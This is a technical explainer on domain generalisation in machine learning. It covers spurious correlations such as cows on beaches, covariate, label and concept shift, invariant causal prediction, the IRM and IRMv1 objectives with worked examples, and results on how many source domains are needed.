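# Domain generalisation: does training on several source domains help a model in a domain it has never seen?

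## The question and the setting

In machine learning, domain generalisation means training a model on data from several distinct sources and then using it on a source that was not in the training data. The sources may be hospitals, countries, camera locations or styles of drawing. Researchers hope that whatever predicts the right answer in every training source will also predict it in a new one.

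The usual illustration is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019). Someone labels photographs of cows and camels and trains a neural network to distinguish them. Most of the cows are in green pasture and most of the camels are in desert. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Training is meant to minimise error on the training photographs, and this shortcut does keep that error low. The landscape is a *spurious feature*, meaning that its relation to the label (the answer the model has to give) changes from one source to another.

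Real systems make the same mistake. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image tagger labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The paper then measures the effect with camera traps, motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in one spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures. A classifier was trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested on images from other days at those locations and from nine new locations with the same species. It mislabelled 19.06% of images at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, a *shift gap* (the difference between accuracy on the target and accuracy on held-out data from the sources) of about 22 percentage points. Cropping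 each picture to a box around the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double that at familiar ones. Scenery is probably part of the problem, but it cannot be all of it. The cameras also differ in lighting, angle and type.

In medicine, the new domain is often a hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to study how well pneumonia detectors carry over from one institution to another. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) cites their work for the concern that such a detector may rely on metal tokens in the image instead of signs of disease. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, describe the practical aim of using data from well-funded hospitals to build a diagnostic tool that also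 works for rural patients about whom nobody has collected data.

Bigger and more varied training sets have not removed the problem. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) reports that 62% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, contain at least one spurious attribute, such as snow-covered ground in pictures of polar bears. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that process both images and text still report objects that are absent from a picture, partly because those objects often appeared with similar backgrounds in training.

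### Terms and notation

*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a *domain* as one source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Many papers call this an *environment*. Here $e$ denotes a domain and $P(X^e, Y^e)$ the joint distribution of its inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. A *source domain* supplies training data. The *target domain* supplies the test data and none of the training data.

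A predictor $f$ takes an input and returns a guess at the label, and a loss function $\ell$ scores the guess. The *risk* of $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. *Pooled training*, technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), merges the data from all source domains and looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss on the merged set, ignoring which domain each example came from. This is how people train models when they don't consider domains, and it is the baseline that any special method has to beat.

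What counts as doing well on unseen domains is less obvious than it looks. One goal is a low average risk over the domains that might turn up. Another is a low risk in the worst of them:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Here OOD stands for "out of distribution" and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all possible domains, of which the source domains are a small part. The two goals can favour different predictors. Suppose one predictor errs on 5% of cases in nine domains and 60% in a tenth, while another errs on 15% in all ten. The first has a lower average error (10.5%) but a much higher worst-case error. The worst case becomes more demanding as the set of possible domains widens, and Arjovsky and colleagues are willing to include environments in which someone has switched off the Sun. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization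 via Quantile Risk Minimization*, point out that minimising the worst case from a handful of source domains is impossible unless one restricts how domains may differ. Every method therefore assumes some restriction, even if its inventors don't state it.

Nobody can test a model on every possible domain, so the standard experiment is the *leave-one-domain-out test*. In an example from *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a researcher trains a model on cartoons, sketches and paintings of dogs and tests it on photographs. The researcher then repeats the experiment with each of the other styles as the target. *Model selection*, the choice of a stopping point and of settings such as the learning rate, must also be done without target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) complain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that some earlier papers never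 explained how this choice was made, so their models may have been tuned on the test domain. One legitimate procedure, despite its similar name, is leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which compares settings by holding out each source domain in turn and keeps the target hidden throughout.

### What shuffling throws away

In an ordinary machine-learning test, the researcher instead shuffles all the data and tests on a random part set aside from training, so training and test examples come from the same mixture. Accuracy on this test is called *in-domain accuracy*. For the camera traps it corresponds to the 19% error, and a researcher could not have predicted the 41% error from it.

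Shuffling also removes information that a model could use during training. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits. The original collection, NIST, came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular version, shuffled it so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike but discarded the record of what stays the same from writer to writer.

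Their cow example shows why the record matters. Suppose 80% of cow pictures from one country contain green pasture, and 90% from a second country do. If equal numbers from both are merged, the figure is 85%, a strong regularity that training rewards a model for using. If the countries are kept separate, the figure differs between them, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" stays the same. That difference is the only sign in the data that a model shouldn't rely on pasture, and it can be faint. With a hundred cow pictures from each country, a difference of ten points is only about two standard errors, so chance could nearly explain it.

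Having many sources therefore doesn't help if they are all alike. In the extreme case Dwork and colleagues describe, all the observed populations are identical and the unobserved one differs markedly from them, so there is little reason to expect lessons from the observed populations to hold in it. In the cow example, a model would learn no more about pasture from twenty countries with 90% pasture each than from one.

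### How domains differ

Two domains can differ in three basic ways.

- The inputs change while the right label for any given input does not (*covariate shift*). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then meets cartoons.
- The labels change in frequency while the inputs that go with each label look the same (*label shift*). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, have medical diagnosis in mind, where diseases cause symptoms: in an outbreak more patients are ill, with the same symptoms as before.
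- The relation between input and label changes (*concept shift*), as when the same symptoms point to one disease in one population and to another disease elsewhere.

Real domains mix these three kinds of shift, which are hard to separate. Suppose 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a symptom. If 1% of patients are sick, someone with the symptom has about a 7% chance of being ill. If 10% are sick, the chance is 47%. Changing only the label frequencies therefore also changes the relation that a diagnostic model has to learn. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) divides the loss of accuracy between domains into three parts, one for each kind of shift. It states that no finite sample reveals their true size, so it offers approximate measures. Sometimes a rough check is enough. Beery and colleagues found that the overall mix of species was similar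 at old and new camera locations, and concluded that label frequencies probably do not explain the gap in performance between them.

Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift also depends on how one describes the input. If the input is the whole image, a cow on a beach is covariate shift, because the picture is unusual but "cow" is still the right label. If the input is only the background, the same picture is concept shift, because a beige background used to indicate a camel and no longer does. Much of the work on domain generalisation amounts to a search for a description of the input whose relation to the label stays the same across domains.

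A model can become less accurate even when only the distribution of inputs changes and the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same (pure covariate shift). Muandet and colleagues explain that a model that cannot represent the true relation exactly learns an approximation, which fits best where training inputs were plentiful. Its errors grow when the inputs move away from those regions.

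### The contrast with domain adaptation

*Domain adaptation* is the most closely related setting, and it differs in what target data the learner may see. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026), which deals with oil and gas drilling and treats each well as a domain, classifies the cases by what target data is available. The table adds two more familiar settings.

| Setting | Labelled training data | What training contains from the target |
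|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | One distribution | The test data follow that same distribution |
| Multi-task learning | Several domains | The test uses those same domains |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | One or more source domains | Inputs without labels |
| Semi-supervised domain adaptation | One or more source domains | Inputs without labels, plus a few with labels |
| Domain generalisation | Usually several source domains | Nothing |

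If a hospital can send its unlabelled scans to the developers, they can use domain adaptation, which means comparing those scans with the training data and adjusting the model. Somebody has to repeat this work for every new hospital or, in the case Muandet and colleagues considered, for every new patient, whereas a model that generalises needs no retraining.

### Where the problem came from

The first domains were patients, in a blood analysis task that Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011). A machine measures physical and chemical properties of thousands of cells in a patient's sample, and an expert then marks by hand the cells of interest, such as lymphocytes. The measurements vary from patient to patient, so a rule that fits one may not fit the next. The researchers trained their method on 10 patients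 and tested it on 25 others. It uses the new patient's whole unlabelled sample when making predictions, which makes it close to domain adaptation, though it needs no retraining. It mislabelled 2.29% of cells, compared with 2.32% for pooled training.

The theory may explain that tiny margin. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) note in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* that looking at a new domain's inputs helps only to the extent that they carry information about how inputs relate to labels in that domain. If they carry none, the method can do no better than pooling.

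The same paper credits Muandet and colleagues with coining the term "domain generalization" in 2013. Their method transforms the data to make inputs from different domains more alike while preserving their relation to the label. In a leave-one-patient-out test on 30 patients, pooled training on the raw measurements reached 92.03% accuracy, and the new transformation used together with the 2011 method reached 94.80%. This gain of 2.77 points is smaller than either reported spread (8.21 and 3.81 points, respectively). The method also did better on voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, but the difference was not statistically significant.

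Both early papers treat all domains, including the target, as random draws from one population, so they aim at the average case, while the causal work that followed aims at the worst case. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the observation that a causal model's predictions keep working when someone intervenes on the inputs or changes the surroundings, whereas a non-causal model's predictions can be badly wrong. To discover causes, the method collects every model whose accuracy holds steady across settings, a set that contains the causal model with high probability. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues applied the idea to prediction from raw inputs such as pixels, which are not variables anyone would put in a causal diagram. They proposed invariant risk minimisation, a training method that seeks features for which the same final classifier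 is best in every source domain.

### More sources and special objectives

Two claims about domain generalisation are easy to confuse, though either can be true without the other. The first is that adding source domains improves accuracy on an unseen target domain. The second is that, given the same source domains, a special training objective does better than pooling their data.

In the cow example, adding a third country in which only 10% of cow pictures show pasture lowers the share in the merged data from 85% to 60%. Pasture is then a much less reliable clue, so pooled training will rely on it less, even without labels showing which country each picture came from. The extra source helps without any special objective. With only the two original countries, where the shares are 80% and 90%, any improvement would have to come from an objective that exploits the difference between them.

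Researchers test whether adding source domains helps by keeping the training method fixed and changing the number or choice of domains. A new source usually brings new examples, and more data might have helped whichever domain it came from, so a fair comparison holds the total number of examples constant. Other evidence comes from large models pretrained on data from which researchers removed the target domain, and from agents trained on few or many simulated worlds. Theorems about how many domains a learner needs are also relevant where their assumptions hold.

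The useful evidence on special training objectives comes from experiments that keep the source domains fixed and change the method. Benchmark comparisons do this on ordinary data, while other experiments plant a spurious feature in the data so that the right answer is known beforehand. Studies of real tabular data, such as medical or census records, test the premise behind the causal objectives, which is that causal features transfer to new domains better than other features do.

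Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization*, report average accuracy on four image collections, one of them taken from the camera traps, for pooled training and fourteen special methods built on the same standard network. Pooled training scored 68.7%. The special methods ranged from 63.9% to 69.5%, and four of them beat pooling, by at most 0.8 points. Each collection has four domains, and every method was trained on three and tested on the fourth, so the comparison cannot show whether pooled training would have done worse with two sources or better with ten.

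## The causal argument and invariant risk minimisation

The case for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) depends on the claim that a causal model's predictions still hold in a new environment. Working out when this is true requires a precise definition of cause, which structural equation models provide.

### Structural equations and interventions

A *structural equation model* gives every variable in a system an equation that computes it from its direct causes, called its *parents*, and some random noise. Suppose a patient's exposure to a germ ($X_1$) affects how severe the infection is ($Y$), and severity affects how far the patient's temperature differs from normal ($X_2$):

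$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2$$

The arrows mean that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. The noise terms $N$ are independent of one another. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly, so one can always generate patients by running the equations in order. If the task is to predict severity, exposure is a *causal feature* because it influences the label, and temperature is an *anti-causal feature* because the label influences it.

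An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. If a hospital gives every patient a drug that holds temperature at normal, the last equation becomes $X_2 \leftarrow 0$. If a hospital has worse thermometers, the equation stays the same but the noise $N_2$ is larger. In the causal account of domain generalisation, each domain results from some intervention on one shared model, and the learner doesn't need to know which equations changed.

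When exposure is fixed at some value $x$, severity is $x$ plus noise, so its distribution depends only on its own equation and on the distribution of $N_Y$. Interventions on exposure or temperature change neither. The relation between temperature and severity can change, however, because it depends on the temperature equation and on how common severe infections are. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who made it in 1943. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, call it the modularity condition.

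The argument can fail in several ways. A new strain of the germ might make the same exposure more dangerous, which changes the equation for $Y$. The features might be indirect causes. Crowded housing predicts infection because it increases exposure, but it predicts infection much less well once everyone wears a mask. Or a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded variable, may influence both the inputs and the label. If old people go out less and also fall more seriously ill, exposure carries information about age, and that information changes when something else starts to determine who is exposed.

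### What a causal predictor gains and what it costs

Arjovsky and colleagues use the same three equations, without the medical story, as their first example. Exposure and the noise in severity both have variance $s$, and the noise in temperature has variance 1. There are two source domains, with $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. Least-squares regression of $Y$ on different inputs gives these weights:

| Inputs used | Weights at $s = 10$ | Weights at $s = 20$ |
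|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

The weights in the last row are $1/(s+1)$ and $s/(s+1)$. Exposure predicts severity with noise of variance $s$, and temperature measures it with noise of variance 1, so the regression gives more weight to the less noisy of the two. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same weight in both domains.

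The causal predictor's stability comes with a larger error in the source domains. At $s = 10$ its mean squared error is 10, while that of the predictor with both inputs is about 0.91. If a hospital then holds everyone's temperature at normal, the two-input predictor's prediction becomes $0.09\,X_1$ and its error rises to about 18.3, while the causal predictor's error is still 10. If a faulty thermometer reads one million for every patient, the two-input predictor's error is about $8 \times 10^{11}$ and the causal predictor's is again 10.

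The predictor with both inputs does better under milder changes. If the thermometer noise rises from 1 to $v$, that predictor's error is $(10 + 100v)/121$, which stays below 10 until $v$ reaches 12. Dropping the temperature reading therefore makes sense only if one expects the new domain to be very different.

Pooled training on equal amounts of data from the two domains gives weights of 0.06 and 0.94, the same as a single domain with $s = 15$. Giving one domain more influence doesn't help much, because any weighted average of the two behaves like a domain with $s$ between 10 and 20, which keeps the weight on temperature between 0.91 and 0.95. Training for the worst of the source domains has the same limitation. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, it amounts to minimising a weighted average of the domains' errors. In *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*,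 Bottou describes this as interpolation between the source domains. A domain with $s = 5$ lies outside their range. It corresponds to 1.5 times the first domain minus 0.5 times the second, and no average with positive weights can produce it. The causal predictor's weights are still correct in that domain.

The example also shows why causal predictors are optimal in the worst case. Take any linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ and let someone set the two inputs to arbitrary values $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its mean squared error becomes

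$$\big((1-a)\,x_1 - b\,x_2\big)^2 + s$$

Unless $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, some choice of $x_1$ and $x_2$ makes this arbitrarily large. The causal predictor is therefore the only one with finite worst-case error. In Bühlmann's general statement for linear models, the causal weights minimise the largest squared error over all domains that leave the equation for $Y$ unchanged. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) states that uniqueness requires interventions of unlimited strength on every variable except the label. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) gives a worst-case result that also covers nonlinear relations, but notes that the invariant predictor may not be the best for a particular new domain.

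Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a version of the causal argument that doesn't mention causes. Suppose some set of inputs has the same linear relation to the label, with the same noise, in every source domain and in the target. A predictor that uses only these inputs has the same error in every domain. In one possible target, all the other inputs are pure noise, so no predictor can do better there. No predictor therefore has a lower worst-case error. The weak point is the assumption that the relation also holds in the target, which nobody can test because there are no data from that domain.

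Whether using only the stable set beats pooling on average over new domains depends on how much the domains differ. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a case in which the strength of the anti-causal relation is drawn at random for each domain. If these strengths have mean zero, using only the stable set is at least as good as pooling. If their mean is not zero, the proof holds only if they vary enough between domains, and pooling can do better when they vary little.

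Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, make the same point using pictures of cows and camels. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one source domain and 70% in another. An invariant predictor ignores the background, which is the right choice if the background never matches in the target domain. If it matches more than half the time, a predictor that uses the background may well do better.

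Bühlmann describes a compromise between the pooled and invariant solutions, called *anchor regression*. It splits the prediction error into a part predictable from the domain and a remainder, and multiplies the first part by a number $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary pooled regression. Larger values make the errors more alike across domains. The resulting predictor minimises the worst-case error over shifts up to $\gamma$ times as strong (in variance) as those in the training data. Somebody who expects moderate shifts should therefore choose a solution between the pooled and the invariant one.

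It is also unclear how much of this applies to photographs. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom cites Bernhard Schölkopf's view that recognising handwritten digits is an anti-causal problem: the digit the writer had in mind caused the pixels. The other replies that a human annotator chose the label by looking at the pixels, so the label is an effect of the image. In that case the relation between whole images and labels should be much the same everywhere, and pooled training has a good chance of finding it. The students expect invariance to matter more when the label comes from something other than the image, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. The dialogue instead attributes errors on cows on beaches to a shortage of data, because training then favours simple rules and a green background is simpler to detect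 than a cow.

### Invariant causal prediction

The argument so far has assumed that the causes are known. Peters and colleagues proposed *invariant causal prediction* to find them from data. For every subset of the inputs, the method tests whether the relation between that subset and the label, including the distribution of the errors, is the same in all source domains. It then reports only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

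A modified version of the infection example shows why it takes the intersection. The noise in severity now always has variance 1, and the two domains differ only in the variance of exposure (10 and 20).

| Inputs | What happens across the two domains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of $Y$ goes from 11 to 21 | Fails |
| $X_1$ | Weight 1, error variance 1 in both | Passes |
| $X_2$ | Weight goes from 0.92 to 0.95 | Fails |
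| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 in both | Passes |

Two subsets of the inputs are invariant, and the only input they share is exposure, the true cause. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves more generally that the direct causes are usually not the only invariant set, but that under certain conditions on the domains they are the unique minimal one.

Adding a hundred more domains that differ only in exposure would not rule out either subset. A single domain with worse thermometers, where the temperature noise has variance 4, changes the weights in the last row to 0.8 and 0.2 and so rules out the subset in that row. An extra source therefore helps this method if it changes something that was the same in all the earlier ones.

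Rojas-Carulla and colleagues want to predict rather than identify causes, so they instead take the subset with the lowest error among those that pass. Here that is exposure and temperature together. This halves the error if the new hospital has the same thermometers. If it has different ones, the subset may be a bad choice, and nothing in the data from the two original domains would show that.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every input the method returns is a real cause. This is because the true set of causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the intersection of the passing subsets cannot contain anything outside it. The guarantee holds for any number of domains, but the returned set may be empty. With one domain there is nothing to compare, so even the empty subset passes and the method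 returns no causes.

Peters and colleagues also give conditions under which the method finds all the causes, for linear models with Gaussian noise. A separate intervention on each input is enough, as is a single extra domain that randomly changes the noise in all the inputs at once. For some causal structures, intervening on one well-placed variable is enough.

In practice the method reports few causes. Bühlmann describes an application to yeast, with activity measurements for 6,170 genes from 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples in which biologists had deleted a gene. The researchers treated these as two domains and looked for the causes of each gene's activity. The method found eight cause-and-effect pairs out of some 38 million possible ones, and six of the eight were correct by the test the researchers used. The method also tends to report nothing when its assumptions are violated.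 If the domains act directly on the label, for example, then with enough data no subset passes the method's own test (barring coincidences). That happens in the original example of Arjovsky and colleagues, where the noise in $Y$ differs between domains and even the true cause fails.

This method is hard to use on images because there are too many subsets of inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, thirty have over a billion, and a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has about $10^{236}$. One can screen out irrelevant inputs first or assume that there are few causes, but these steps don't remove the difficulty in general. Gu and colleagues show that even with two domains and linear relations, deciding whether any subset has the same non-zero weights in both is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. Statisticians have developed other ways to search,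 and *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes several, including one that treats the choice of variables as Bayesian inference.

Even a fast search over subsets of the inputs would fail on images, because no subset of pixels corresponds to "the cow". The learner has to construct the right features itself.

### The IRM objective

IRM splits a predictor into a *representation* $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, $w$ would be the last layer. (The name "classifier" also covers regression.) A representation yields an *invariant predictor* if a single $w$ is optimal on top of it in every domain. The ideal problem is to find the most accurate predictor of this kind:

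$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of source domains and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first and then $w$. Minimising the sum favours accuracy, and the constraint enforces invariance. For the usual loss functions, the constraint requires the average label among examples with given features to be the same in every domain where those features occur.

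In the infection example, the representation "exposure" satisfies the constraint, but "exposure and temperature" does not, because the best weights differ between $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. A representation that outputs zero for every patient also satisfies the constraint, but it predicts badly, so minimising the sum rules it out. The constraint allows the distribution of the features to differ across domains. The variance of exposure is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so a method that required matching feature distributions would discard the true cause.

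The constraint is hard to enforce because checking it requires further training. For each candidate representation, one would have to find the best classifier in every domain.

### From the ideal problem to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues arrive at a practical version, IRMv1, in several steps. They first replace the constraint with a penalty $\mathbb{D}$ that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in domain $e$:

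$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that domain. For linear regression, the best classifier has a formula:

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\,Y^e\big]$$

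Minimising this penalty can lead away from the invariant solution. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, so that $c$ controls how much temperature gets through, and let $w = (1, 0)$. The invariant solution is $c = 0$, where the penalty is zero. But at $s = 10$ the penalty is about 83 for $c = 0.1$, 1.7 for $c = 1$ and 0.83 for $c = 10$, so an algorithm that moves step by step towards lower values would increase $c$. The penalty is large when $c$ is tiny but nonzero because the best classifier compensates with a huge weight on the second feature.

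Multiplying through by the inverted matrix solves this:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\,w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\,Y^e\big] \Big\|^2$$

This is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example it equals $c^2 s^2$, which is smooth and has its minimum at $c = 0$.

Multiplying all features by 0.01 and $w$ by 100 still shrinks the penalty by a factor of 10,000 without changing the predictions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* therefore fixes $w$ in advance and trains only $\Phi$. This loses nothing, because the representation can absorb any rescaling or mixing of features that $w$ would have performed.

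They then fix $w$ to the single number 1, so that $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself. It may seem that a lone number can't reveal much about invariance, but for linear predictors it is enough. A theorem in the paper says that one can split a predictor with weight vector $v$ into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every domain if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e$$

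In words, scaling the predictor slightly up or down must not reduce the error in any domain.

One can solve this by hand for the infection example. For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the condition is

$$s\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0$$

It has to hold at both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket is zero, so $b = 0$, and then $a$ is 0 or 1. The total error over the two domains is 60 for the predictor that always outputs zero ($a = 0$) and 30 for the causal predictor ($a = 1$). IRM therefore selects the causal predictor, using only two domains and no information about which input is the cause.

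For squared error, the penalty with $w = 1$ is the same (up to a constant factor) as the squared derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. That form makes sense for other losses and for nonlinear $\Phi$, and it gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2$$

For the pooled predictor from the example, the derivative is about +0.59 at $s = 10$, where a slightly smaller predictor would be better, and −0.59 at $s = 20$, where a slightly larger one would be. These sum to zero, so pooled training stops there, but the IRMv1 penalty is the sum of their squares, 0.69. The total error is 1.9 for the pooled predictor and 30 for the causal one, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 41 before the causal predictor has the lower score. The sample code in the paper weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily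 as the error.

Neural networks train on *mini-batches*, which are small random samples of the data. A derivative computed from a small sample is noisy, and squaring it gives a result that is too high on average. IRMv1 instead multiplies the derivatives from two separate samples of the same domain. Because the noise in the two derivatives is independent, their product is correct on average.

The resulting problem isn't convex, even for linear predictors, so the outcome can depend on where training starts. Training can get stuck, for example, at the zero predictor, which always satisfies the condition. The penalty also tests only whether $w$ is the best *linear* classifier, and Arjovsky and colleagues leave open whether some predictors that are not invariant could go unpenalised.

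Ahuja and colleagues remove the restriction to linear classifiers by turning IRM into a game. Each domain has its own classifier, and the prediction is the average of them all. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the error in its own domain. The game is in equilibrium when changing any one classifier would not reduce the error in its domain. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria correspond exactly to the invariant predictors for a broad range of classifiers, including certain neural networks. In their experiments, the game did about as well as IRMv1 or better, and its results varied much less from run to run.

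### The guarantee for linear models

IRM enforces invariance across the source domains, but the aim is invariance across all domains. Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues says when the first implies the second. The label depends on hidden variables $Z_1$, while other hidden variables $Z_2$ may be related to $Z_1$ and to the noise in any way, differently in each domain:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

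The noise $\epsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. The learner receives only $X^e$, a list of $d$ numbers produced by mixing the hidden variables with a fixed matrix $S$. Some linear map can recover $Z_1$ from this mixture. This setup extends invariant causal prediction, which requires the causes to be among the observed inputs.

Let $\Phi$ be a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent features and discards the other $d - r$ directions. The theorem says that if $\Phi$ yields an invariant predictor in at least

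$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

source domains, and these lie in *linear general position*, then the predictor is invariant in all domains. General position is a requirement of diversity. For every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^e X^{e\top}\big]\,x - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e \epsilon^e\big]$$

from the different source domains must together span more than $d - r$ dimensions. (The paper's definition of general position actually asks for strictly more domains than the formula gives.)

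The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the predictor's weights differ from the correct ones, and call the difference $x$. Because the classifier is optimal in every source domain, each domain's vector must lie in the space of directions that $\Phi$ discards. That space has only $d - r$ dimensions, but under the general position assumption the vectors span more than $d - r$.

Two random halves of one dataset fail the condition, since their vectors are the same. The condition is otherwise mild, because it holds with probability one when there are enough domains and their covariance matrices are picked at random. Real domains are not picked at random, however. The infection example fails the condition for $r = 1$ no matter how many values of $s$ are added, because $s$ changes the domains in only one way. Two domains were still enough in that example, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

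The number of domains is the more serious demand. With 100 inputs, the formula gives 199 domains for a representation of rank 1, 100 for rank 10 and 52 for rank 50. *Invariant Risk Minimization* calls the theorem pessimistic, and its simulations needed far fewer domains. They extended the example to ten causal and ten anti-causal inputs and used three training domains, where the formula gives 12 for rank 10. IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than pooled training or invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, some of which had hidden confounders.

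These results are for linear representations, but the networks that confuse cows with pastures are nonlinear. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each additional domain also removes one degree of freedom in the nonlinear case, but they write that they could not formulate a suitable version of general position and prove that it almost always holds. The paper therefore offers no guarantee for neural networks, and its evidence for them is an experiment with coloured digits. In notes on the paper, last edited in April 2022, Bottou wrote that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem" but that it was too early to give up.

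## Theoretical limits and the number of domains needed

The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues doesn't cover neural networks or cases with fewer source domains than its formula requires. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) addressed both gaps for a simple model of the data, with mostly discouraging results.

### A threshold for linear models

In their model every example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and two groups of hidden features that depend on it:

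$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The *invariant features* $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every domain, while the mean and variance of the $d_e$ *domain-dependent features* $z_e$ change from one domain to the next. The learner receives only a mixture of the two groups, $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, though the mixing loses no information. The learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ source domains, so small samples cannot explain any failure.

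If $f$ is linear, $E > d_e$ and the domains are not a degenerate set, every useful linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the domain-dependent features. If $f$ is linear but $E \le d_e$, and the domain means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses domain-dependent features and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor. In that case, IRM's exact solution relies on features that may change in the target domain, because IRM minimises error under the constraint.

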